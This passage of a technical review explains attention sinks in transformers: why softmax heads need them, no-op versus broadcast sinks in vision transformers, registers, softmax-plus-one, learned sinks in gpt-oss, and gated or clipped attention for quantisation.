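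The proof uses only two properties of softmax, and Ran-Milo notes that it extends to any form of attention that has both:

- The total weight of each query never falls below some fixed positive number.
- Adding a key never increases the weight of a key that is already there.

If we multiplied all softmax weights by 0.2, they would always add up to 0.2 instead of one, and the head would still need a sink. Making the weights sharper or flatter wouldn't remove that need either. ReLU attention, as defined above, has the second property but not the first, because its total can fall to zero.

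The zero sink that Xiao and colleagues tried also lacks the first property, because the weights on real tokens can shrink towards zero together. Their model still used its initial tokens as sinks, so a model may form a sink even when the proof does not require one.

A gate, which is a learned multiplier between zero and one, can also remove the need for a sink if it depends on the query. Such a gate can shrink the head's whole output at ordinary tokens and leave it intact at the trigger. If the gate on each value depends only on that value, it shrinks the value equally for every query. It can't block A for an ordinary token and let A through for the trigger, so the argument about crushed values still applies. In language models of 10 to 350 million parameters, Wang (2026) found in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that gates controlled by the value alone left the sink in place, while mechanisms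 controlled by the query removed it.

### Removing sinks while keeping softmax

Among other problems, the enormous vector entries that accompany sinks make models harder to compress. Engineers could try to remove sinks by penalising attention to the first token, spreading the weight more evenly or adjusting the weights after training, but all of these methods keep the total attention weight at one. Ran-Milo therefore expects that, in heads that have to switch on and off, they will either make the no-op less reliable or cause an equivalent sink to form at another position, or in another head or layer.

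In the trigger task, a single-layer model has no other token to use as a sink, so it would have to become less accurate if it couldn't use its current one. A language model has more tokens that could serve as sinks. In OLMo-7B, for example, full stops already share the sink's attention weight with the first token.

Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that sinks are hard to remove by design. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the 124-million-parameter version to an interaction between a learned constant added to every query, the first feed-forward layer's processing of the position signal, and the structure of the key matrices. On average, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention weight. Setting the query constant to zero reduced this to 25%, and swapping the processed position signals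 of the first two tokens reduced it to 3.5%.

But each of these components is missing from some other type of model that still has sinks. So if a new design leaves one out, training may just produce the sink in another way. We'd expect this if models need sinks, but also if sinks are merely easy to learn.

### How far the result reaches

The proof is about an artificial task, and it requires a tiny worst-case error across all possible sequences, including very rare ones. A language model, by contrast, learns to reduce its average error, so it can tolerate mistakes on unusual texts. With 16 tokens and the content used in the experiments, and taking the proof's constants at face value, the error would have to be below one millionth for the proof to guarantee that the marker gets at least 90% of the weight in 95% of sequences. Training stopped at one hundredth. The trained models still formed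 sinks, but the theorem doesn't explain why they did so at that level of error, though a tighter proof might.

The start marker is another simplification. It is always present and carries no content, so losing its value does no harm. In many language models, the input begins with an ordinary word instead. Their early layers give the first token enormous entries, which seem to turn it into a marker, whatever the word.

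The proof also relies on moving tokens. It limits what A contributes at B by placing the two directly after the marker, which works because the vectors in the task contain no information about position. In a language model, a token's vector at position 50 may never occur at position 2. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result that allows for position. It considers a head that must output zero at some tokens and copy earlier tokens at others, and it assumes that the marker's value is zero. The best solution must then use the marker as a sink if no weighted average of the tokens' vectors is zero and the values preserve every direction in which the tokens vary. The paper reports that both conditions hold in trained language models.

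They also give some evidence that real heads do similar work. In 13% of the heads in Llama 3.1-8B and 21% of those in Gemma 7B, the first token and the previous token together get at least 60% of the weight, with at least 10% on each. We'd expect roughly this pattern from a head that copies the previous token at some positions and does nothing at others.

All these results depend on requiring zero output. If a head only has to avoid moving information between tokens, each token can attend to itself. The head then still adds something to the residual stream, but it computes this from the token's own vector, much as a feed-forward layer does. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention weight on the token itself, but only 0.6% of heads in Llama 3.1-8B did.

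They argue that sinks are more common than tokens attending to themselves because sinks usually need smaller query and key matrices. In a simple case of 1,000 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to each other, making each token attend to itself takes matrices about 32 times as large by their measure. This is because a sink needs only one direction that every query matches, while attending to itself requires telling each token apart from all the others.

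The training objective also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from a small model. The model has about a million parameters, too few to tell us much about large models, but the result is consistent with the proof, in which the need for a sink comes from both softmax and the requirement to output zero.

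## Two kinds of sink in vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues found that some attention sinks are far from no-ops. In these sinks, nearly every position attends to the same token, whose value vector is of ordinary size, so the head adds nearly the same vector at every position.

Vision transformers cut an image into small squares called patches and treat each patch as a token. They usually also have a class token, whose final vector can serve as a summary of the image. Every token can attend to every other token, so a sink can collect information from the whole image.

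### How to tell them apart

Fesser and colleagues call a position a sink for a set of queries if each of those queries gives it a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$. With a no-op sink, the head's output for those queries is close to zero. With a broadcast sink, the value is large enough to matter and the queries all receive roughly the same vector. (Broadcast in global workspace theory is much wider, since it reaches the whole system.)

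The first diagnostic is the length of the sink's value compared with the other values in the same head. Suppose a query gives the sink a weight of $1-e$, where $e$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The head's output is then

$$o = (1-e)\,v_s + r$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value and $r$ is what all the other tokens contribute. Their weights add up to $e$, so $r$ can be at most $\varepsilon V$ long, where $V$ is the length of the longest value. If the output is at most $\delta$ long, then $(1-e)\,v_s$, which equals $o - r$, is at most $\delta + \varepsilon V$ long. This gives

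$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the longest value vector has length 10 and the output has length at most 0.1, a sink with 99% of the weight must have a value no longer than about 0.2. With 90% of the weight, the limit rises to about 1.2. With 50%, it is 10.2, which rules out nothing, because the other values, which share the remaining weight, could cancel the sink's value. So a no-op sink must have a value near zero only if it takes nearly all the weight.

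The second diagnostic is the rank of the update, which is the set of vectors the head adds across all positions. If they all come from one sink, they are multiples of the sink's value and the update has rank one. Real updates are never exactly rank one, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which is the total squared length of the vectors divided by the largest part of it that lies along any single direction. Ten identical vectors have a stable rank of 1. If five of them instead point in a second direction, at right angles to the first, the stable rank is 2. A no-op sink with a tiny value can also produce a rank-one update, so identifying a broadcast sink requires both diagnostics.

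Adding the same vector at every position leaves the differences between positions unchanged. A broadcast sink could therefore also prevent the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe, even though its head has a non-negligible output.

### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that call for one kind of sink or the other. Each sequence had 32 tokens, nearly all of them random vectors.

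In the no-op task, a single head had to leave some tokens unchanged by adding nothing, and cancel others completely. The first token was the same in every sequence and didn't count towards the error. The trained head gave this token 99.3% of the attention weight when it had to add nothing and 1.2% when it had to cancel a token. The first token's value vector was about 1/125 the average length of the others.

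In the broadcast task, a model with two attention layers had to find a source token, whose position varied, and add a rotated copy of it to every token. Both layers gave the source more than 90% of the weight on average. The attention maps of both tasks therefore show strong sinks, but changing the sinks had very different effects on the error:

| Change to the sink | Error, no-op task | Error, broadcast task (second layer) |
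|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Value of the sink in another sequence | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Value of an ordinary token in another sequence | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.14 | 2.27 |

In the no-op task, setting the sink's value to zero made no difference because it was already almost zero. Replacing it with an ordinary value hurt performance a lot, so the attention weight on the sink was large enough to carry a large update.

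The swap between sequences, the most informative test for the broadcast task, showed that the sink's value carried the specific message. Swapping in the other sequence's source value moved the model's output towards the correct answer for that sequence, and the error against that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other sequence changed the output by about as much, but not towards that answer.

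The same swap in the first layer hardly moved the output towards the other answer, but zeroing the source's value there raised the error to 4.37. So a sink can have a high weight and be essential to the task without directly carrying the message that reaches the output.

### Both kinds occur in trained models

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on images without labels. In its two largest versions, L and G, the main sink is the class token in the early layers and patches in the later ones. Some heads in DINOv2-L have a sink on nearly 80% of images, while heads next to them never do.

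Fesser and colleagues plotted the sinks in DINOv2-G by value length and stable rank and found two clusters. Sinks in the first cluster, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as the others in the same head, as expected of no-op sinks. Sinks in the second, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about one.

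They then intervened on both kinds of sink in trained models and measured how far the final patch vectors moved. For the no-op sinks, setting the value to zero or swapping in the sink value from another image moved the vectors little. Inserting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink moved them much more. The toy task showed the same pattern.

The broadcast sinks only partly matched their toy task. Setting the sink's value to zero or removing attention to the sink changed the patch vectors substantially, so these heads were adding something that later layers used. But swapping in the sink value from another image, or the head's average sink value, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. This suggests that the sinks in the tested heads added largely the same information for every image, and little about the image itself.

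### Registers

Researchers earlier thought sinks in vision transformers were a kind of memory. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patches in the largest DINOv2 model end up with very long vectors, mostly in plain background areas. These patches have lost much of the information about their own position and pixels, but they contain a lot about the image as a whole. A simple classifier given only one of these patches could identify the model of a car 85% of the time, compared with 11% for an ordinary patch.

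Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches as storage and losing information those patches should represent. To fix this, they added a few registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Each starts as a learned vector, takes part in attention like any other token, and is discarded at the end. With registers, the very long vectors disappeared from the patches, and DINOv2's score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35 to 55.

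The registers gave the sinks somewhere else to go. In the version of DINOv2-G with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers took over most of the sink attention from the patches and the class token. Most of the sinks on registers had very short values, and a smaller group had ordinary values and updates of rank close to one, so both kinds had moved. (The published plot of the two clusters is in fact labelled as showing this version. The plain model may separate less cleanly, though Fesser and colleagues also show both clusters in OpenAI's CLIP.)

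For classification, other tokens seem to hardly need to read the image information stored in registers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) took vision models of four sizes and replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points at each size.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, studied OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. When they switched off the few neurons that create the very long vectors, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each head one extra key and value, the same for all images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%.

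These results are consistent with the swaps by Fesser and colleagues. A classifier can extract information about the image from a sink's vector, but this doesn't show that the rest of the model depends on that information. Tasks that need more detail than a single label might depend on it more.

### What a gate does to each kind

A gate should make no-op sinks unnecessary, but it provides no new way to send a shared message. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training four versions of ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer.

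One version of ViT-L was standard, one had a gate, and a third had a separate global pathway, which computes one weighted average over all tokens and adds it back at every position, in an amount that each position controls. The pathway isn't a token, so it can't attract attention. In the toy broadcast task, the model didn't use the pathway at first, and the most attended token still drew 91% of the weight in the second layer. Adding a penalty on whatever part of the attention output is common to all positions reduced this to 6%. The fourth version of ViT-L had the gate, the pathway and the penalty.

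| Version | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The last three columns are probe scores, which measure how well a simple linear classifier performs on the model's vectors. For ImageNet, the classifier identifies what an image shows. In the other two tasks, it labels every pixel, and a score of 1 would be perfect.

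The gate eliminated the no-op sinks, but broadcast sinks became about forty times as common. Adding the pathway and penalty to the gated model removed 86% of the broadcast sinks. The version with the fewest sinks had the worst probe scores, so removing sinks does not in itself improve a model.

The drop in no-op sinks is weaker evidence than it looks because the standard model had very few sinks of any kind, about one for every 800 heads examined on an image. A head counted as having a sink if at least 90% of queries gave the same token at least half their weight. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every query, the standard model had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56.

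Also, some of the 3.80 may be no-ops rather than broadcast sinks. The count relied on the length of the sink's value (at least half the average of the others) and didn't check the rank of the update. The gate acts after the values are combined, so it could cut a head's output to almost nothing even when the head attends to a token with a long value.

Each version was trained only once, and the two with the pathway also started with a different scaling of the layers' outputs, so the small differences in probe scores are weak evidence. In a separate set of longer runs, with three models of each type, a gate alone raised the ADE20K score from 0.166 to 0.186, and registers alone raised it to 0.187. Using both raised it to 0.200, which suggests that they don't just do the same thing.

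### What this means for language models

A high weight on a sink does not by itself show that a head is abstaining, though it is often read that way. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), for example, surveys all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B and treats each head's weight on sinks as its rate of abstention. The paper's sinks include the first 64 positions, line breaks and any key that takes more than 5% of the attention. The weight on these would measure abstention only if their value vectors were close to zero.

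The head-removal tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues support this caution. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, they could safely remove 0.4% of heads when they chose them by first-token weight, but 8.3% when they chose them by output size.

Fesser and colleagues tested only vision models, and their results may not carry over to language models. In a left-to-right language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so a sink there can broadcast only information that doesn't depend on later tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) relaxes this restriction in trained models and reports gains in reasoning about text and images, so the first token may be able to carry useful content when given access to it.

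Sun and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the swapping experiments. They found that the sinks in Llama 2-7B add a nearly constant vector. In Llama 2-13B, they set the two enormous entries in the first token's vector to zero, and perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they instead set the entries to their average values, perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model therefore needs these entries but not any variation in them. However, zeroing the entries changes the sink's key as well as its value, so the experiment doesn't show whether the damage came from losing the constant vector or from losing a place to put unwanted attention.

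*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) leaves the same question open for models that also process sound and video. It also describes the sink's contribution as a shared constant, and it reports that scores fell after a change to the sink's keys removed most of the attention to the sink.

A head can pass information to later layers even with a constant vector, if it adds the vector at some positions and not at others. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes sinks that may work this way in the language model Phi-3 Medium. One head in an early layer has two sinks, and each later token attends mainly to one or the other. The head's outputs fall into groups according to which sink the token attended to, and similar groups are still visible many layers later. Zhang and colleagues interpret the shared vector as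 a tag for the stretch of text a token belongs to.

They also show mathematically that a two-layer model can use such a tag to average only the numbers after a separator. Their evidence from Phi-3 is less direct. It is mostly visualisations for individual prompts and compression experiments in which models that lost some of their sinks benefited less from worked examples in the prompt. Compression changes much else in a model, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the tags. They suggest that the no-op account may still be right for the first token, and that tagging describes sinks that appear later and depend on the text.

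## Softmax-plus-one and learned sinks

Trained models turn ordinary tokens into attention sinks because softmax gives them no empty item to attend to. Designers can provide one by adding a constant to the softmax denominator. The change takes about a line of code, and some large models released since 2025 include a version of it.

### Miller's proposal

The programmer Evan Miller argued for this change in a 2023 essay, *Attention Is Off By One*. His formula, often called softmax-plus-one, is

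$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

Softmax suits a choice in which one option must be chosen, such as picking the next word. But the model adds a head's output to the residual stream, and sometimes a head should add nothing. Miller thought this mattered most in models with many specialised heads, because a specialised head has nothing useful to add at most tokens. MIT HAN Lab quotes his description of the result as a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed".

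With the extra 1 in the denominator, a head can abstain by giving every item a strongly negative score. All the exponentials approach zero, and so do all the weights. When an item matches well, the 1 makes little difference. A single item with a score of 5 has an exponential of 148, so it gets 99.3% of the weight instead of 100%.

Miller also wanted to make models easier to quantise, which means storing their numbers in fewer bits. The enormous vector entries that accompany sinks, called outliers, make this hard. The essay argued that if models produce outliers because their heads have no easy way to do nothing, providing one should remove the outliers, but it reported no experiments.

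### Earlier null options

Miller's idea has several forerunners. In 1993, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published statistical models for translating between French and English. The models match each French word to an English word that could have produced it, but some French words have no counterpart. In "beaucoup de pain" (much bread), for example, nothing in the English corresponds to "de". Brown and colleagues therefore added an invisible null word to every English sentence as another possible match. A French word can match the null word instead of a real one, and the probabilities still add up to one.

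Jiasen Lu and colleagues used a similar method for image captioning in 2016, which they called a visual sentinel. Before generating each word of a caption, their model divides its attention among regions of the image and the sentinel. Words such as "of" depend little on the image, so the model can give the sentinel most of the weight. The sentinel still contains information from the model's memory of the caption so far, so the model uses what it has learned about language to predict these words.

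The closest forerunner of Miller's formula is "add_zero_attn", an option that PyTorch's standard attention module has had since 2019. It adds a key and value made entirely of zeros, which gives exactly the same formula, but it is off by default.

### Why the added 1 is an empty item

The extra key is all zeros, so its score with every query is 0. The exponential of that score is $e^0 = 1$, which is the 1 in Miller's denominator. The extra value vector is also all zeros, so its weight adds nothing to the output.

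The 1 also fixes the point at which a head starts to abstain. We can move that point by replacing the 1 with $e^b$, where *b* is a number that the model learns. The null item then has a score of *b* instead of 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^b$ gives

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^b + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}} = \frac{e^{s_j-b}}{1 + e^{s_1-b} + \dots + e^{s_n-b}}$$

Adding a learned constant exp(*b*) to the softmax denominator has the same effect as subtracting *b* from every score and then applying softmax-plus-one. This could make abstaining easier to learn, because the model can raise *b* instead of lowering the scores of all the poor matches, as it must with softmax-plus-one alone.

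### The null option as a gate

Adding a constant to the denominator is also equivalent to keeping ordinary softmax and multiplying its output by a gate. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, give a short proof. Let *Z* be the sum of the exponentials of the real items' scores, and let *L* be its natural logarithm. Then

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} \times \frac{Z}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b-L}}$$

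The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is the sigmoid of $L - b$, which rises smoothly from zero to one and equals one half when $L = b$. This second factor is the same for every item, so it acts as a gate on the whole head.

In the first section's example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give an *L* of 2.4 and, with *b* at 0, a gate of 0.92. The scores −8, −9 and −10 give an *L* of −7.6 and a gate of 0.0005. The gate differs because it depends on how large the scores are relative to a fixed number.

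*Heads of Security* (2026) adds adjustable biases to attention scores to defend against malicious instructions hidden in text. It describes the same effect in a model with a learned sink. Adding the same bias to every token's score, but not to the sink's, changes the tokens' total weight. If the sink's score gets that bias too, the bias cancels out, as in ordinary softmax.

The gate cannot change how the real items compare with each other. If A gets three times as much weight as B under ordinary softmax, it still does so with the null option. The head's output keeps its direction and only its length changes. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) objects that a term in the denominator gives limited control over the weights. The same scores have to determine both which item is best and whether any item is good enough. (The next section covers gates that a model computes separately from the scores.)

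### The null option competes with the whole crowd

The gate depends on *L*, which combines all the scores. *L* is never below the highest score and can exceed it by up to the logarithm of the number of items. When one item scores far above the rest, *L* is close to that item's score, so the gate tests whether the best match is good enough. When many items have similar scores, *L* can be high even if none of them is a good match.

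Suppose every item has a score of −5 and *b* is 0:

| Number of items | Sum of exponentials (*Z*) | *L* | Total weight on the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.027 | −3.6 | 0.026 |
| 148 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 100,000 | 674 | 6.5 | 0.999 |

The null option gets almost all the weight when there are only four poor matches. Its share falls to about 0.1% with 100,000 equally poor matches, so the head's output is nearly the same as under ordinary softmax.

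A rule that compared only the best score with a threshold would reject 100,000 such items just as it would reject four. That would be closer to the condition for access in neuronal workspace theory, where a content's own activity has to be strong enough, so many weak items can't meet the condition through their combined scores.

A larger constant doesn't solve the problem. Raising *b* to about 10 would bring the total weight on the 100,000 items down to 0.03. But suppose the same head reads a context of four items, one of which is a good match with a score of 3. The items would get 95% of the weight with *b* at 0 but less than 0.1% with *b* at 10, so the head would give almost no weight to a match it should have used.

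Training could instead lower the scores of poor matches. With 100,000 items, those scores would have to fall from −5 to about −15 to bring the total weight back to 0.03. But a trained model can't keep lowering its scores as texts get longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that softmax heads in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary must spread their weight thinly once the text is long enough. This is because the scores stay between fixed bounds *m* and *M*, so no item among *n* can get a weight above $e^{M-m}/n$.

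By the same reasoning, the null option's share of the weight is at most $e^{b-m}/n$. For example, if *b* is 0 and no score can fall below −10, the null option can take at most about 2% of the weight in a text of a million tokens.

This may do little harm if the many tokens' value vectors point in unrelated directions and so largely cancel. Whether they do depends on the model.

### A test with thousands of documents

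Gollapudi and colleagues measured how the number of documents in the input affects a language model with 600 million parameters. They trained the model to read a question and a collection of 256 documents, and to output the ID of the document that answers the question. They then tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000 documents.

The model's first choice was correct 95.8% of the time with 500 documents from MS MARCO, a set of web search questions and passages, but only 0.2% of the time with 10,000. In layer 19, where the model begins to settle on an answer, the part of the attention output that came from the correct document fell from 91% of the output's length to 1%, while the whole output became only 36% shorter. So the other documents' values did not cancel out, and the layer kept adding a large vector made mostly from the wrong documents. The outputs for different questions also became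 much more alike, as we'd expect if the values had a large component in common.

Another version, trained with a learned constant in the softmax denominator of every layer, was correct 96.5% of the time with 500 documents but only 2.5% of the time with 10,000.

The gate equivalence explains why the constant could not have helped much. To find a document, the head must give the correct one more weight relative to the others, but the gate multiplies all the weights by the same number. At best, the constant could have reduced how much wrong information the head passed on.

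In this experiment, it probably didn't do that either. Gollapudi and colleagues used the constant in training but not in the main tests, and turning it on for testing raised accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The large number of documents may have kept the gate open. With 10,000 documents, the layer 19 heads that search for the answer typically had an *L* of about 23 or more. The constant was 14 at the start of training, and the adjustment for collection size would have raised it to about 18. If training left it near that level, the gate would have been at least 98% open.

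Multiplying all the scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size worked much better, raising accuracy with 10,000 documents to about 17%. This widens the gap between the scores of good and poor matches as the collection grows. It helps a head find an item, but the head still has no way to reject them all because the weights must add up to one.

### Softmax-plus-one in trained models

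Most tests of softmax-plus-one have measured sinks and outliers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small models in the style of GPT-2 on texts of 256 tokens. They compared ordinary softmax with softmax-plus-one, and Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters in training, with their own variant, OrthoAdam. The results for models of 130 million parameters were as follows:

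| Attention and training algorithm | First token gets the most weight | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 53% | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-plus-one, Adam | 2% | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 42% | 446 | 20 | 23.1 |
| Softmax-plus-one, OrthoAdam | 2% | 10 | 7 | 22.8 |

The first column of results shows how often the first token gets more weight than any other token, across all head-query combinations. It doesn't show how much weight the token gets, but Kaul and colleagues report this for two 130-million-parameter models. The first token received 46% of all attention in the model with softmax and 4% in the one with softmax-plus-one.

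Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme entries dominate a vector, and is about 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve. Softmax-plus-one reduced the first token's kurtosis by two thirds and its largest entry from about 7,000 to about 1,100 on average, but hardly changed the kurtosis at other positions. OrthoAdam had nearly the opposite effect, and only the two changes together removed almost all the outliers.

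Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate solutions. That seems too strong, because a change to attention alone removed most of the size of the first token's outliers. But the results are evidence against Miller's suggestion that outliers in general come from heads that must always attend to something.

Their compression tests don't show whether softmax-plus-one alone makes models easier to compress. When they stored each weight of the standard 130-million-parameter model in 4 bits, perplexity rose from 22.9 to 680. With both changes, it rose only from 22.8 to 24.0. They did not run this test on a model with softmax-plus-one alone, and their larger models, with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters, had either both changes or neither.

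Perplexity without compression was about the same in every version, so a null option doesn't seem to make small models much better at predicting text. This makes sense if the first token is already an adequate substitute.

Kaul and colleagues also tested why the first token becomes the substitute under ordinary softmax. They trained a model in which every position could attend to all of the first ten tokens. One of the ten still dominated, but it was about equally likely to be any of them. So the first token has no special role beyond being visible to every query.

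### A second comparison, with more sinks left over

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, propose a different replacement for softmax, which a later section covers. For comparison, they also trained models of 340 million parameters with softmax-plus-one and with a learned sink:

| Attention | Heads with a sink, threshold 0.2 | Heads with a sink, threshold 0.3 | Kurtosis | Lowest and highest entry |
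|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48% | 35% | 6,453 | −271 and 179 |
| Softmax-plus-one | 24% | 16% | 574 | −48 and 84 |
| Learned sink | 19% | 9% | 1,800 | −36 and 107 |

The sink columns use the metric of Gu and colleagues, so a head counts as a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds the threshold. The kurtosis figures are calculated over the entries of all the vectors together, so they aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.

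Softmax-plus-one and the learned sink both reduced sinks and outliers, but neither eliminated them. The learned sink left fewer heads with sinks than softmax-plus-one did, but its kurtosis was three times as high. Zuhri and colleagues trained the models for only 10,000 steps and did not test them on any tasks, so small differences between the two methods may not mean much.

The sink metric can also make a null option look more effective than it is. Suppose a head gives 0.75 of its weight to the null item and 0.25 to the first token. The metric doesn't count this as a sink because 0.25 is below the 0.3 threshold, even though the first token gets all the remaining weight. The count used by Kaul and colleagues avoids this problem because shrinking all the token weights by the same factor doesn't change which token gets the most.

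Zuhri and colleagues also report the percentage of attention weights that are exactly zero, which was below 0.2% for all three types. In theory, neither ordinary softmax nor softmax-plus-one ever gives a weight of exactly zero, and the few zeros come from rounding. This percentage is therefore a poor measure of abstention. A head that gives 99.9% of its weight to the null item has almost no output, even if all its weights on real tokens are above zero.

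Softmax-plus-one left many more sinks here than in the models of Kaul and colleagues. The measures differ, but text length may also matter. Zuhri and colleagues trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. With 256 equally poor matches, the null item gets more than half the weight only if their scores are below −5.5, and with 4,096 the scores must be below −8.3. A high score for the first token may then be easier to learn than such low scores, as may have happened with the zero sink of Xiao and colleagues. No one seems to have tested this by varying text length alone.

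### Learned sinks in released models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They were the first well-known large models to include a learned sink. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Miller's essay and the work of Xiao and colleagues.

Each head in gpt-oss has one learned number, the *b* in the formula above, which acts as the sink. As *Heads of Security* describes, the model appends this number to the head's list of scores and applies softmax to the whole list. It then discards the sink's weight and multiplies the remaining weights by the values, without rescaling them to add up to one. If the sink gets 90% of the weight, the tokens share the other 10%, and the output is a tenth as long as it would be without the sink.

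MIT HAN Lab contrasts the learned number in gpt-oss with the learned sink token that Xiao and colleagues tested. A sink token has a key, so its score can vary with the query, while the number in gpt-oss is the same for every query. The share of weight this number takes still varies, because it depends on the scores of the other tokens. But a head can't raise the number at tokens where it should do nothing, so it has to lower the scores of everything else.

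A learned sink is particularly useful in layers with a short attention window. Layers in gpt-oss alternate between attending to the whole text so far and only to a band of recent tokens. In the banded layers, most positions can't attend to the first token, so it can't serve as their sink. A short window also limits how far *L* can exceed the best score. With 128 tokens, the difference is at most 4.9, so the same constant can work at any point in a long text.

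Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, an open-weight model from December 2025, also combines learned sinks with short attention windows. Five out of every six layers attend only to the last 128 tokens.

The first token still matters in models with built-in sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the first token's vector in gpt-oss-20b still has enormous entries, and that sinks appear and disappear from layer to layer. The paper suggests that the sinks are stronger in the layers that attend to the whole text, because only in those layers can every position attend to the first token.

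The gpt-oss model might still need the first token because its built-in sink has no value vector. A head that uses the built-in sink can only shrink its output, while a real token can also supply a constant vector, as many sinks do in ordinary models. If gpt-oss needs such a vector, it has to get it from a token.

This explanation is a hypothesis. The crowd effect could produce the same pattern, because the layers that attend to the whole text are also the ones where thousands of poor matches can together outweigh the built-in sink. Giving the built-in sink a learned value could separate the two explanations. If the first token then lost its role even in long texts, the missing constant vector would be the better explanation.

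MIT HAN Lab speculates that the learned sinks may help gpt-oss work with weights stored in 4 bits. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that the sinks would not be enough by themselves, since softmax-plus-one left the outliers unchanged in most positions. But the models they tested were at most about a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-20b, and OpenAI may have used other methods to control outliers.

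## Clipped softmax and gated attention

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed two changes that act after softmax, whereas softmax-plus-one and learned sinks change softmax itself. Clipped softmax turns small attention weights into exact zeros. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a gate, which the model computes separately from the attention scores. The researchers wanted to make models easier to quantise, but developers of large language models have since adopted versions of the gate for other reasons.

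### Where BERT's outliers occur

To run a model in 8 bits, an engineer replaces each number with the nearest of 256 evenly spaced values. If a vector's entries lie between −2 and 2, except for one outlier of 735, the 256 values have to be about 3 apart to cover the whole range. Nearly all the ordinary entries then round to the same two or three values.

Bondarenko and colleagues looked for the source of such outliers in BERT. They ran it on sentence pairs from a language comprehension test and recorded every entry more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. Over 97% of these outliers were at delimiters (separator tokens, full stops and commas), and they occurred in only seven of the 768 entries.

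The entry with the most outliers corresponded to a head that often gave almost all its weight to delimiters, whose value vectors were small, so the head's output was small too. Clark and colleagues had suspected this kind of no-op in 2019. In other sentences, the head gave part of its weight to ordinary tokens, so it updated some positions and left the rest nearly unchanged. A vision transformer showed a similar pattern, with background patches in place of delimiters.

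### How no-ops lead to outliers

Bondarenko and colleagues explain the outliers as a side effect of no-ops. For a head to add almost nothing, the delimiters must take nearly all the weight, which requires a large gap in scores. Suppose a separator competes with 127 other tokens that all score 0. The separator needs a score of 9.4 to leave the others 1% of the weight, 11.8 to leave 0.1%, and 14.1 to leave 0.01%, and no finite score can reduce their share to zero.

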